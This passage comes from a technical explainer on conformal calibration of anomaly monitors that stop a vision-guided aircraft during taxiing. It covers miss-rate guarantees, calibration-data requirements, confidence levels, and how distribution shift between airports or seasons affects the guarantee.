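The argument shows that the safety guarantee in Corollary 1 still holds, and improves it by the factor p. It doesn't establish the corollary's claim that the distributions are equal, or the lemma's bound on the miss rate among faults that happen in service. An early alarm stops the aircraft, which may then never have a fault. If this happened in 30 of the 60 runs with an early alarm, only 70 faults would occur, and the monitor would miss 10 of them, or 14%. The aircraft would be just as safe, but an operator who checked the fleet's records might conclude that a monitor with a 10% bound was faulty. The right check is to divide the number of missed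 faults by the total number of runs and compare the result with p times the bound.

The argument also requires the same controller in both versions. If a human pilot drives the calibration runs, the aircraft may take a different path from the start, and its camera will record different images. The coupling then fails even if the weather is the same.

### How much the fault probability matters

Replacing p with 1 makes the guarantee much weaker when faults are rare. If one run in three has a fault and the miss bound is 10%, at most about 3.3% of runs break a limit, but Theorem 2 gives a bound of 10%. The table shows the effect for other fault probabilities.

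| Runs with a fault | Largest risk per run with a 10% miss bound | Miss bound needed for a risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 3 | 3.3% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2% | 50% |

The bottom row shows why a low risk per run may not be enough. A monitor that missed half of all faults would meet the 1% target in a context where faults are rare, but it would offer little protection when a fault occurred.

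The operator also has to estimate p. If 33 of 100 calibration runs have a fault, the operator can be 95% confident that p is below about 42%. With a 10% miss bound, this gives a risk of at most 4.2%.

The operator can avoid estimating p by ranking all 100 calibration runs, not only those with a fault, and giving each fault-free run an infinitely high score. Suppose the alarm sounds at any score above the lowest fault score. The monitor can then miss a fault in the next run only if that run has the lowest score of all 101, which has a probability of at most 1/101, or just under 1%. This matches the product, because the miss rate with 33 fault scores is 1/34, and a third of that is about 1%.

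However, the original theorem's bound remains valid if faults become more common, as long as the mix of faults stays the same. If the rainy season raises the share of runs with a fault from one in ten to one in two, a risk of 1% becomes 5%, but a miss bound of 10% is still 10%. An operator who doesn't trust the weather statistics may prefer this weaker guarantee.

### Seven kinds of bad weather

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic graphics.

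The perception network was a simple one, with four layers of 256 units each. The researchers found that more complex networks, including the convolutional networks often used for images, did little better on the training data. The perception network's 40,000 training images, like the autoencoder's, showed only clear mornings.

Every run began in clear weather. In one run out of three, on average, the simulator then introduced one of seven disturbances:

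- night-time darkness
- motion blur
- random image noise
- rain
- rain with motion blur
- snow on the tarmac
- falling snow with snow on the tarmac

The simulator also picked a severity from 1 (a slight change) to 5 (an almost completely blocked view). The disturbance began between 13 and 19 seconds into the run and took five seconds to reach full strength.

The researchers made 100 calibration runs, in which the simulator's record of the true state triggered the fallback. They then tested the monitor on 900 new runs from the same context. They varied δ and compared the miss rate with the bound. They counted an alarm as a miss if it came after the first fault, even by only one second.

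The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting. The false alarm rate was close to zero even with a miss bound of 5%, which is very good for a score with no direct connection to the perception network. The disturbances evidently raised the autoencoder's error well above its usual clear-weather range.

This result also suggests that the monitor was calibrated on few fault scores. With 19 or fewer, a bound of 5% would have made the alarm sound at every step, so the calibration must have produced at least 20. It probably didn't produce many more than 33, because only about a third of the runs had any disturbance, and the mildest disturbances may not have caused a fault.

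When the researchers set the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. If this result covers all 900 test runs, the true failure rate in this context was below about 0.33%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee was much weaker, since even with the fault probability included, it would have allowed about 30 failures in 900 runs.

Harmless misses probably explain part of the difference. The guarantee counts every missed fault as a failure, but an error of 2 metres is outside the error set and would still leave an aircraft that follows its estimate well within the 6-metre limit. And since the weather took five seconds to get worse, an alarm that came a second late could still stop the aircraft in time.

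### Were the stops necessary?

The researchers also simulated what would have happened without the fallback. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would have ended in failure, and the rest would have stayed on the runway.

These unnecessary stops are consistent with a false alarm rate near zero, because a false alarm is a stop in a run with no perception fault. Most of these stops must have followed real but harmless faults. If the fallback stopped the aircraft in 300 of the 900 runs, up to about 60 trips ended early unnecessarily. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest tuning monitors to detect only the faults that lead to a failure.

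In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) tried this on the same kind of task. Their aircraft, a Cessna Caravan simulated in X-Plane, also used a vision network to follow the centreline at 5 metres per second. They computed the positions and headings from which the network would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway, then trained a classifier to recognise the images the camera would record there.

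For comparison, the researchers also labelled images by the size of the network's error. Some large errors were harmless because the steering program later corrected the aircraft's path, but a monitor based on error alone would still have intervened. Their own labels avoid some of these interventions, but required about 15 hours of computation and a simulator that could show the runway from any position. Sinha and colleagues' taxiing monitor needs only recorded runs.

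A third comparison tests whether stopping at the alarm is enough to avoid an accident. *Dual Stress* (2026), which studies a monitor for robots that navigate by MPC, reran 85 simulated collision scenarios with full braking from the alarm onwards, and this prevented 82 of the collisions. It did not test the same braking at other times, so we can't tell how much the alarm's timing contributed. Braking earlier would probably have prevented collisions too, and a monitor that always sounds the alarm would do very well on this measure. In the taxiing experiment, the near-zero false alarm rate rules out constant alarms as an explanation.

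### What the taxiing experiment leaves open

The perception network had not been trained on these disturbances, but the monitor had been calibrated on the same kinds. Sinha and colleagues chose seven kinds in advance and drew the disturbances for both the calibration runs and the test runs from that list. This is the right way to test Corollary 1, which assumes the same context in both. But it doesn't test how the system would handle a disturbance that never occurred during calibration, such as smoke or a cracked lens.

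All seven also change large parts of the image, which makes them fairly easy for an autoencoder to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which their network sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline in clear morning light and steered the aircraft towards it. When the aircraft started from the same point at night, the marking was too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft completed its trip.

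An autoencoder trained on clear mornings might reconstruct that marking well and give the image a low anomaly score. If such faults were common in the calibration runs, the threshold would have to be very low to catch them, and the aircraft would stop on many ordinary mornings. The experiment's good result therefore depends on the kinds of fault it included as well as on the method.

The researchers also used only one set of 100 calibration runs. The conformal bound holds on average over many possible sets, so a miss rate below it for one set is encouraging but not a strong test. Simulated runs are easy enough to produce that the researchers could have repeated the calibration many times, as Luo and colleagues did with their driving data.

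As the calculation with the exact tubes showed, Theorem 1 doesn't strictly cover this aircraft, whose fallback plans pass only a sampled check. The bound on the total risk therefore needs another term:

Prob(a run breaks a limit) ≤ p × (δ + 1/(M + 1)) + Prob(the fallback fails despite a timely alarm).

The theory gives no value for the added term. The only evidence that it is small comes from the test runs, in which the aircraft always stopped on the runway. An operator could estimate it from supervised runs, since these always have a timely alarm. But 100 runs without a failure would show only that the term is probably below 3%. The guarantee that calibration runs are perfectly safe also depends on Theorem 1, so on a real runway someone should be ready to take over.

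### Why the aircraft can't resume its trip

A single alarm ends the run, even if the rain stops a minute later. Sinha and colleagues leave resuming normal operation for future work because it would need a more complex statistical analysis.

A low anomaly score doesn't mean that the estimate is good again. Calibration limits the fraction of bad estimates that get a low score, but an operator who wants to resume the trip needs to know what fraction of low scores come from bad estimates. Suppose that after an alarm the estimate is still bad in 90% of cases, and that the score is low for 5% of bad estimates and 95% of good ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 45 bad estimates and 95 good ones then have a low score. Almost a third of the apparent recoveries are false, even though the monitor catches 95% of bad estimates.

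Each time the aircraft resumed, the system would have a new chance of missing a fault. If the aircraft could resume twice and each of the three parts of the trip had its own 5% miss bound, the bound for the whole trip would rise to 15%. The calibration data doesn't support a 5% bound for the later parts, because the operator keeps only the score at the first fault of each run. Later scores may behave differently, for instance if the rain eases but leaves drops on the lens.

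An operator could instead treat the restart as a new run. Someone would check the stopped aircraft's position and confirm that the controller had a valid pair of plans. But every run in the experiment began in clear weather, not drizzle, so the operator would need to calibrate for restarts separately.

Later designs allow the system to return from its fallback to normal operation, but not with the same guarantee. In AESOP, Sinha and colleagues prove that the planner still has a path to a recovery region when the drone resumes its task, but they assume the drone's position is known. In Chakraborty and colleagues' design, the fallback slows the aircraft whenever the classifier flags an image, and the network regains control when an image seems safe. Their calibrated guarantee covers the share of dangerous images the classifier catches, not the probability that a whole run is safe.

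The taxiing simulator would be a good place to test such rules. Sinha and colleagues released it as open-source software, and it can make a disturbance fade as well as grow during a run.

### Tests on real machines

A full hardware test would need a perception network that actually fails, a calibrated monitor and a fallback plan that works without the network. No such test of the 2023 design seems to have been published. The drone demonstrations of AESOP and of FORTRESS, the system by Ganai and colleagues, come closest to the planning part of such a test, but neither demonstration tests what happens when the position estimate fails.

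Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration that used several different safety monitors to keep a taxiing system safe when its neural network had defects. The demonstration supports the general idea of guarding an imperfect network, but it did not test the conformal bound.

Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated a machine-learning system for automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to Boeing (2025), the team digitally recreated normal airport activity, and pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft, much as they do with an autopilot in flight.

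A pilot acting as the fallback can see the runway, whereas the 2023 design has to stop the aircraft using only its speed. To test that design on the Caravan, engineers would need an independent position measurement accurate to well under 1.3 metres, the distance limit of the error set. They would also need at least 20 runs with real perception faults to use the same 5% miss bound as in the simulator.

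## How much calibration data a new deployment context requires

Those 20 faults are the bare minimum for a 5% bound. Runs without a fault don't count towards them, however many images the camera records. With M faults, a monitor that ever stays silent has to accept a miss rate of at least 1/(M + 1). Sinha and colleagues therefore require

M > 1/ε − 1,

where ε is the largest accepted miss rate. Their theorem treats every run as if it had a fault, so ε is also the risk tolerance of the whole system. The condition gives 10 faults for 10%, 20 for 5%, 100 for 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%. One fault fewer is enough in each case if the operator uses the exact miss rate, as with the 19 fault scores earlier.

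### From faults to runs

Collecting 20 faults takes about 60 runs on average if one run in three has a fault, as in a context with frequent bad weather, and about 2,000 if one run in a hundred does. To be 95% sure of collecting 20, the operator should plan for about 80 runs in the first case and 2,800 in the second.

The operator doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance and may stop at the twentieth fault, because that decision depends only on the number of faults, not their scores. Stopping when the scores look good would invalidate the guarantee.

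Calibrating a monitor takes more runs when the network fails less often. If the network fails in one run in a thousand, the operator needs about 20,000 runs to set a monitor with a 5% miss bound. This requirement seems absurd, since an aircraft with such a network would leave the runway in at most 0.1% of runs even without a monitor.

An operator who wants only a bound on the risk per run can avoid this by ranking all the runs instead of only those with a fault. About 20 runs are then enough to bound the risk at 5%, and about 1,000 to bound it at 0.1%, however often faults occur. But the bound may provide very little information about the monitor. If 19 runs pass without a fault, for example, the operator can leave the monitor off and still claim a 5% bound, because the chance that the next run is the only one of the 20 with a fault is at most 1/20.

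### One calibration set, used on every trip

The condition M > 1/ε − 1 has a second weakness, which matters more in practice. It gives a miss rate averaged over all the sets of faults the operator might have collected, but the operator collects only one set and uses the threshold computed from it on every later trip.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated an obstacle detector for a four-legged robot. They point out that the averaged guarantee would require fresh calibration data for every new test, which nobody collects, so they used a guarantee that holds with stated confidence for the calibration data they had.

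The same can be done for the taxiing monitor. Let G(s) be the probability that a fault has a score of s or lower. If the monitor sounds the alarm above a threshold s, its true miss rate is G(s). The operator doesn't know G, but if the scores vary continuously, the values G(a₁) to G(a_M) for the M fault scores behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the threshold at the lowest fault score, the true miss rate is the smallest of these M numbers. It exceeds ε only if all M of them do, so

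Prob(true miss rate > ε) = (1 − ε)^M.

More generally, if the threshold is the j-th lowest fault score, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters j and M + 1 − j. Its mean, j/(M + 1), is the averaged guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) contains a short proof of the equivalent result for conformal prediction, and *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) traces the result to work by Vovk in 2012.

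With 20 faults and the threshold at the lowest score, the average miss rate is 4.8%. But the chance that the true rate is above 5% is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance that it is above 10% is 12%. A manufacturer that calibrates separately at 100 airports can expect the monitors at about 12 of them to miss more than 10% of faults. Lower miss rates at the other airports bring down the manufacturer's average, but they don't reduce the risk to a pilot based at one of those 12.

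To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most ε, the operator needs enough faults, M, that (1 − ε)^M ≤ 0.05, which means M must be roughly 3/ε.

| Largest miss rate | Faults for the averaged guarantee | Faults for 95% confidence in the set collected | Runs for 95% confidence if 1 in 3 has a fault | Runs for 95% confidence if 1 in 100 has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 87 | 2,900 |
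| 5% | 20 | 59 | 177 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 897 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,985 | 299,500 |

A test team could collect enough data for the first two rows but not for the last, at least on a real runway. Aviation's risk targets are even lower than the last row's.

The taxiing experiment looks somewhat weaker by this standard. If its 100 calibration runs produced 33 faults, the 10% setting put the threshold at the third-lowest score. The average miss rate was then 8.8%, but the true rate had about a 35% chance of exceeding 10%. Even with the threshold at the lowest of the 33 scores, the operator could claim only that the miss rate was at most 8.7%, with 95% confidence, so the experiment's 5% bound holds only on average.

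A predictor calibrated on a small dataset can fall short of its target coverage. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) studied networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations and attach an error range to each prediction. With 100 calibration samples and a target of 90%, they found that about 46% of the calibrated predictors covered the true value less than 90% of the time, and about 10% did so less than 86% of the time. In their method, the engineer sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the software calculates the threshold from the Beta distribution.

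In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) does much the same for classifiers, picking the least cautious threshold that meets the requested miss rate and confidence. For a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, the threshold is the lowest score if the operator has fewer than 93 faults, the second-lowest with 93 to 123 faults, and the third-lowest from 124 faults.

### Do conventional methods need far more data?

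Luo and colleagues argue that conformal calibration has a special advantage because it needs only on the order of 1/ε faults, while conventional statistical learning needs on the order of 1/ε². At ε = 0.001, that would be a thousandfold difference.

The argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one. If the operator tests a monitor with a fixed threshold on M independent faults, then with 95% confidence the true miss rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 20/(2M)). Even if the monitor catches every fault, certifying a miss rate of at most ε with this bound requires M to be at least ln 20/(2ε²). That is about 600 faults for ε = 5%, 15,000 for 1% and 1.5 million for 0.1%.

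The arithmetic is right, but Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to a rate near 5% because it allows for any true rate between 0 and 1. Chance makes the observed rate vary most when the true rate is near one half, and much less when it is near 5%. Luo and colleagues call the bound the tightest possible up to constants, which is true over all rates together but not for rates close to zero.

A direct calculation requires only 59 faults, a tenth of what Hoeffding's inequality requires, provided the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate were above 5%, the monitor would catch 59 faults in a row less than 5% of the time. Choosing the threshold from the data doesn't require more faults, because setting it at the lowest of the 59 fault scores gives the same guarantee.

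Both kinds of guarantee therefore need a number of faults proportional to 1/ε. At every level in the table, a high-confidence guarantee for the actual calibration set needs about three times as many faults as the averaged guarantee. The averaged guarantee is weaker, which is why 30 faults are enough for it at a 5% miss rate. Luo and colleagues are right that 30 faults can't establish that rate with high confidence, because a monitor that misses 5% of faults would catch 30 in a row about 21% of the time.

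They also argue that the conformal guarantee always holds, while the conventional one holds only with a stated probability. But both guarantees can describe the same monitor. If the threshold is set at the lowest of 59 calibration scores, the miss rate averages 1.7% across calibration sets and, with 95% confidence, is at most 5%. The average includes the bad calibration sets but doesn't show how high their miss rates are.

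Conformal calibration rests on weaker assumptions than the confidence calculation, which needs independent calibration faults. It needs only exchangeability between the past faults and each new one, so it still works when the new situations are related to one another, such as several moments from one drive. Sinha and colleagues already assume independent runs, so an operator who accepts their theorem can claim both guarantees.

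### What faults beyond the minimum are good for

For a useful monitor with few false alarms, Luo and colleagues offer a rule of thumb from their experiments of about 1.5/ε − 1 faults (roughly 30 for a 5% miss rate), slightly more than the minimum. With 30 faults the threshold is still the lowest score, as it is with 20, and the lowest of 30 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 20. The extra ten faults therefore reduce the average miss rate from 4.8% to 3.2%, but they don't reduce false alarms and may add a few. The threshold can't move up to the second-lowest score until there are about 40 faults.

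Collecting more faults makes the threshold depend less on a single unusual run. With 20 faults, one camera glitch that causes a fault with an unusually low score can make the monitor stop the aircraft on every trip. The operator can't just delete that fault, because the next fault might be like it.

The runs without a fault are still worth keeping because they can be used to estimate the false alarm rate. Zwart recommends fixing the threshold first and then measuring its practical effects on separate data. The taxiing operator already has such data, since the fault-free runs play no part in setting the threshold. If 67 of the 100 calibration runs had no fault and none of them would have set off the alarm, the false alarm rate is below about 4.4%, with 95% confidence.

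The miss bound and the false alarm estimate are strictly valid only if the team chose the monitor before using the calibration runs. If the team tries five anomaly scores on those runs and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms, neither is strictly valid. The team should choose the score using other data, for example from a simulator.

### Is calibration cheaper than retraining?

Sinha and colleagues report that they certified the aircraft with "orders of magnitudes fewer samples" than they needed to train the network, comparing 100 calibration runs with 40,000 labelled images. But each run contains many images, and during calibration the instruments record the true position and heading at every step, the same information that labels the training images. If a run lasted a minute, with one step per second, 100 runs would contain up to 6,000 labelled images. That is about a seventh of the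 training set, so the saving would be less than one order of magnitude.

The calibration data contains fewer images than the training data but covers more weather conditions. All the training images came from clear mornings, while the calibration runs covered 100 separately drawn environments, about a third of them with some disturbance. On a real airfield, this variety is the expensive part, because the test team has to wait for conditions such as snow, whereas a camera can record thousands of images in an hour.

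The researchers used 40,000 images to train the network from scratch, so that number is also the wrong measure of how much data retraining needs. Adapting an existing network to rain might take far fewer images, but they did not try it, so we can't tell how many from their experiment.

Dixit and colleagues also tested a pre-trained obstacle detector that they had fine-tuned on a small set of rooms like those in which the robot would work. Fine-tuning alone gave no bound on missed obstacles, so they used some of the data for fine-tuning and the rest to calibrate the fine-tuned detector. Both calibrated detectors, the original and the fine-tuned one, guided the robot through 100 new simulated rooms without a collision.

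A retrained network would also need calibration, so keeping the existing network saves all the work of retraining and leaves all the scarce data for calibration. It doesn't help the aircraft complete more trips, though. If retraining reduced faults from one run in three to one in thirty, the aircraft would complete many more trips, but collecting 20 faults for calibration would take about 600 runs instead of 60.

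The saving is greater for a larger network, which generally needs more data for retraining but no more faults for calibration.

### The cost of a fault

Stopping the aircraft safely at each fault during the calibration runs requires a second positioning system that works in the same rain, such as a satellite receiver that uses corrections from a ground station. Someone has to install this system for the trials.

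The instruments have errors too. If they may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, an error of 1.4 metres in the network's estimate can measure as 1.2, and the supervisor misses the fault. The operator can prevent this by lowering the threshold for a fault from 1.3 to 1.1 metres of measured error, with a similar allowance for the heading. The supervisor is then never late, although it will stop some runs a little early.

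Time is the other main constraint. At ten runs an hour, 60 runs take six hours and 2,000 take 200 hours. Testing only in bad weather saves time, but each kind of fault must make up the same share of the sample as it would in normal operation. Smearing the lens with grease would produce 20 faults in an afternoon, but those faults would provide no information about the ones fog causes.

Keeping the natural shares is difficult when the team provokes faults deliberately, but it can instead collect enough faults of every kind. With seven kinds of disturbance and 20 faults of each, 140 in all, the operator can set a threshold for each kind and use the lowest. The monitor then has an average miss rate below 5% for each kind, and so for any mixture of them, without having to identify the kind. This requires seven times as many faults, and the lower threshold causes more false alarms.

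The taxiing experiment fell well short of this. Its 33 faults were of seven kinds, or about five of each, which supports a bound of only about 17% on any one kind. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe the same difficulty in aircraft design, where a large dataset may still contain very few samples for a particular part of the surface. Any guarantee for one part of the context needs calibration data from that part.

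### Ways to need fewer faults

A simulator can produce thousands of faults overnight, and if these were exchangeable with real ones, the operator would need no real faults. Dixit and colleagues calibrated their detector entirely in simulation, for a safety rate of 85%, then tested the robot in a real room with 30 different arrangements of chairs. It was safe in 90% of the trials. This is encouraging, but 3 failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 24%, so the test doesn't confirm that the rate is within the 15% allowed. A room with chairs is also easier to simulate than wet snow sticking to a lens.

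Statisticians have looked for ways to use synthetic data without fully trusting it. In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) match the ranks of a few real scores to those of many synthetic ones, and prove a coverage guarantee that needs no assumptions about how similar the real and synthetic scores are. When the scores are well aligned, the predictions are much more precise than those from the real data alone. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a result from the real data with one from the real and synthetic data together.

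Both methods still need real faults. A guarantee that holds for any synthetic data must hold even when those data are worthless, so it must rest on the real faults alone. Ten real faults are too few for an unconditional guarantee that a monitor misses at most 5% of faults, unless the monitor always raises an alarm. Synthetic faults can reduce false alarms by making the alarm threshold less variable, but they reduce the number of real faults needed only if the operator assumes the simulator is accurate.

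Reusing faults from earlier airports has the same problem. The operator can treat 15 faults from the last airport and 5 from the new one as 20 calibration faults only if fault scores have the same distribution at both airports. Reweighting the old faults to match the new weather may help, but it requires further assumptions.

An operator with many airports has a sounder way to use old records. Suppose it picks one fault at random from each of 19 airports, and the twentieth airport is like a random pick from the same group. The new airport's faults are then exchangeable with the 19 old ones, so the averaged 5% guarantee holds there before the aircraft makes any calibration runs. Dixit and colleagues use this idea when they treat each room as one sample. Here too the guarantee is an average, so the monitor could miss every fault at one airport in twenty.

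A better anomaly score reduces false alarms but doesn't lower the minimum amount of calibration data required. With very few faults, improving the score is still probably the most useful thing an engineer can do.

The operator can also collect faults faster by counting smaller errors. If calibration treats any error above 0.8 metres as a fault, more runs will have one, so 20 scores will take fewer runs, though the number of faults needed stays the same. An aircraft whose error grows past 1.3 metres must also have passed 0.8, so an alarm raised by the time the error reaches 0.8 metres is also in time for 1.3. The scores at these smaller errors are usually lower, so the threshold drops and the aircraft stops more often. The proof applies only if the supervisor also triggers the fallback at 0.8 metres in the calibration runs.

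Some monitors can be calibrated without examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors of this kind that detect when a robot's planned actions become inconsistent or its task stops progressing. They suit robots whose failures are rare or expensive. But, as with AESOP's detector, a threshold set from normal runs alone can't bound how often the monitor misses a failure.

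### Where one context ends and another begins

All these numbers apply to one deployment context, and somebody has to decide how broad that context is. A context as broad as "European airports, all year" needs only one set of 20 or 59 faults. But its guarantee is an average, so the monitor may still fail every winter at a northern airport. A narrow context such as "this runway in October" gives a more informative guarantee, but with ten trips a day and one fault in a hundred trips, the operator would need 200 days to collect 20 faults, which is far longer than the month lasts.

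The operator must be able to draw calibration runs from the whole context, which in practice limits how broad the context can be. If the context is the whole year, trials in October can't represent February, so the operator must either spread the runs over the year or restrict the certificate to the seasons that the trials covered.

Weather also makes real runs less independent than simulated ones. In the taxiing simulator, the weather is drawn at random for each run. On a real runway, ten runs on the same wet afternoon share the same rain, light and puddles. Twenty faults from three wet days may therefore provide little more information than three faults. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the true miss rate need not follow the Beta distribution when the calibration scores depend on one another, so the table's confidence levels would be wrong. A cautious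 operator would use only one fault from each wet day. If one day in three is wet, collecting the minimum of 20 faults would then take two months, even if the aircraft fails on every wet run.

Sinha and colleagues give no test for when a change is large enough to create a new context. Their proof offers some guidance, because it holds only if the distribution of anomaly scores at the first fault stays the same.

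A new camera almost certainly changes the deployment context, because both the perception network and the autoencoder receive different images. A retrained perception network or a new autoencoder almost certainly does too, because the network makes different errors and the autoencoder gives different scores. A new controller may change the context by taking the aircraft along different paths. New tyres probably don't, although they may affect the fallback plan. If the certificate is for a fleet, the context includes small differences between the aircraft's cameras, so the operator should calibrate on several aircraft instead of one.

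For a new season or airport, the operator could test the old threshold by counting the faults it misses. But to be 95% confident that the old monitor still misses at most 5% of faults, the operator needs 59 new faults without a single miss, which is already enough data to set a new threshold. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new data whenever conditions change, since about 50 unsafe examples were enough in most of their experiments. That is reasonable for recorded traffic, but an aircraft that has a fault in one run in a hundred would need about 5,000 runs to produce 50 faults.

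Detecting that an old threshold has failed badly takes much less data. If the monitor now misses half of all faults, it has a 97% chance of missing at least one of five new faults. A short trial at each new airport is therefore worth running to check for gross failures, although a monitor that catches all five faults could still have a true miss rate of up to 45% at the same 95% confidence.

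## When deployment differs from the calibration runs

An operator who keeps an old alarm threshold at a new airport still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. Theorem 2 allows for the change with its penalty Δ, the *total variation distance* between the fault data from the calibration runs and the fault data from later trips. For two distributions P and Q with densities p and q,

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

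The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no outcome can come from both. A missed fault is one of the events A, so a change from P to Q can raise its probability by at most this distance.

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of faults in the calibration context. At the new airport, smoke from burning fields causes 15% of faults, and the other 85% are like the calibration faults. No calibration run had smoke, so the distance is 0.15 and the bound rises from 5% to 20%. The true miss rate may be nearly that high. If smoke faults never score above the threshold, the monitor misses 0.85 × 5% + 15%, or about 19%, of all faults.

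A shift of the same size can also do much less harm. Suppose fog's share of faults rises from 20% to 35%, rain's share falls by the same amount, and each kind of fault keeps its old scores. The distance is again at most 0.15. Even if every miss happened in fog, a 5% average miss rate would mean that the monitor misses a quarter of fog faults. At the new airport it would then miss 0.35 × 25%, or 8.75%, of all faults, far below the bound of 20%.

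Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound Δ tightly without further assumptions. Their Δ can also be larger than necessary, because it depends on the true state and the estimate at the first fault as well as the score, while the monitor uses only the score. If faults happened at a different distance from the centreline, Δ would grow even if every score stayed the same. Computing Δ from the scores alone would never make it larger.

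A few trial runs can't measure even this smaller distance. Two samples of a continuous score have no values in common, so a direct calculation gives a distance of 1 even when both samples come from the same distribution. Sorting the scores into ranges avoids this problem but hides any differences within a range. A small sample may also miss rare faults. If smoke causes 10% of faults, a sample of ten faults has a 35% chance of including none caused by smoke.

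### New surroundings and new paths

The fault data can change because the environment changes, or because the controller takes the aircraft to different places. Suppose a network mistakes a painted marking for the centreline, as in the tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, but only when the aircraft is close to the marking. A human pilot who stays within a metre of the centreline during the calibration runs never triggers this fault, but an automatic controller that drifts further in the same crosswind does.

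Collecting the data with the same controller and a ground-truth supervisor removes this second cause, because the supervised and deployed systems behave identically until the first alarm or fault. The monitor also plays no part in the supervised runs, so the operator can choose a different risk tolerance later and reuse the data. A new planner or a new error set would require new runs. (Dixit and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by calibrating for the worst error over all the positions a robot could take in a room.)

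The method has no effect on a change in the environment, such as a new season.

Sometimes a new controller changes the environment too. If a car drives faster past a crossing, pedestrians may hang back, and data about how they walked in front of a slow car no longer apply. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, studied this case. Their simulated car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of everything within a certain radius of it. Conformal calibration sets the radius so that 90% of pedestrians stay inside it. After each round of runs, the planner updates the car's route and uses

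new radius = calibrated radius + β × (largest change in the car's commands),

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond. The new route depends on the new radius and the radius on the route, so the planner either searches for a pair that fits or uses a formula that bounds the change in advance.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations per round. With the added term, the radius shrank from a cautious starting value while at least the target share of pedestrians stayed inside it. Without the term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds, even though the car had fresh calibration data every time.

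In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 runs per round. The radius started at 8 metres, and the first calibration gave 1.31 metres. To allow for the other quadcopters' reactions, the formula set the next radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth round, the radius was about 1 metre. No method had a collision, so this test doesn't show that the correction was necessary. The researchers attribute the lack of collisions to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid them.

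The guarantee relies on Hoeffding's inequality, so every round needs at least 150 runs for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The guarantee also needs a trustworthy β, which for the taxiing aircraft would be a limit on how much the fault data can change when the aircraft's path changes slightly. It would be hard to justify such a limit for a network that may suddenly follow the wrong marking.

### Weighting the old faults

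If the operator knows how the environment has changed, the old faults can count in new proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method, in which each calibration score has a weight equal to its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of its conditions in the new context divided by their probability in the old one. Applied to the taxiing monitor, the rule is to stay silent at a score a only if

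(w + the sum of wᵢ over fault scores aᵢ ≤ a) / (w + the sum of all wᵢ) ≤ ε,

where wᵢ is the weight of the old fault score aᵢ, w is the weight for the current conditions and ε is the largest accepted miss rate.

Suppose 80 of 100 old faults happened in rain and 20 in fog, and the new airport will have equal numbers of rain faults and fog faults. Each rain fault gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each fog fault gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The operator can calculate these weights from weather records without observing any new faults, provided rain and fog each cause faults at the same rate as before. Multiplying all the weights by the same number makes no difference.

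Weighting makes the data less informative, because a few fog faults now determine much of the threshold. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a rule of thumb for this loss, the effective sample size (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which here is 100²/156.25 = 64. The 100 weighted faults are therefore about as informative as 64 unweighted ones, and the miss rate varies more from one calibration set to another.

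Rare conditions can require much more calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the likelihood ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Because the weights have to average 1, this region can hold only about 1% of the new inputs. Yet any bound that scales with the largest weight reduces the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 21, so an operator who needed 59 faults would then need more than 1,200.

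The method assumes *covariate shift*, which means that how often each condition occurs can change, but the distribution of scores within each condition can't. An airport with brighter lights may break this assumption by changing the scores in fog. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the new conditions must also have occurred during calibration. The operator can't reweight the smoke faults, because the calibration data contains none.

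The standard theory in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the likelihood ratio is known. Software can estimate the ratio from unlabelled images, but it is hard to rule out a small error in the estimate when each image contains 32,768 numbers. Describing the images with a handful of weather categories loses detail but is more trustworthy.

### Leaving room for an unknown shift

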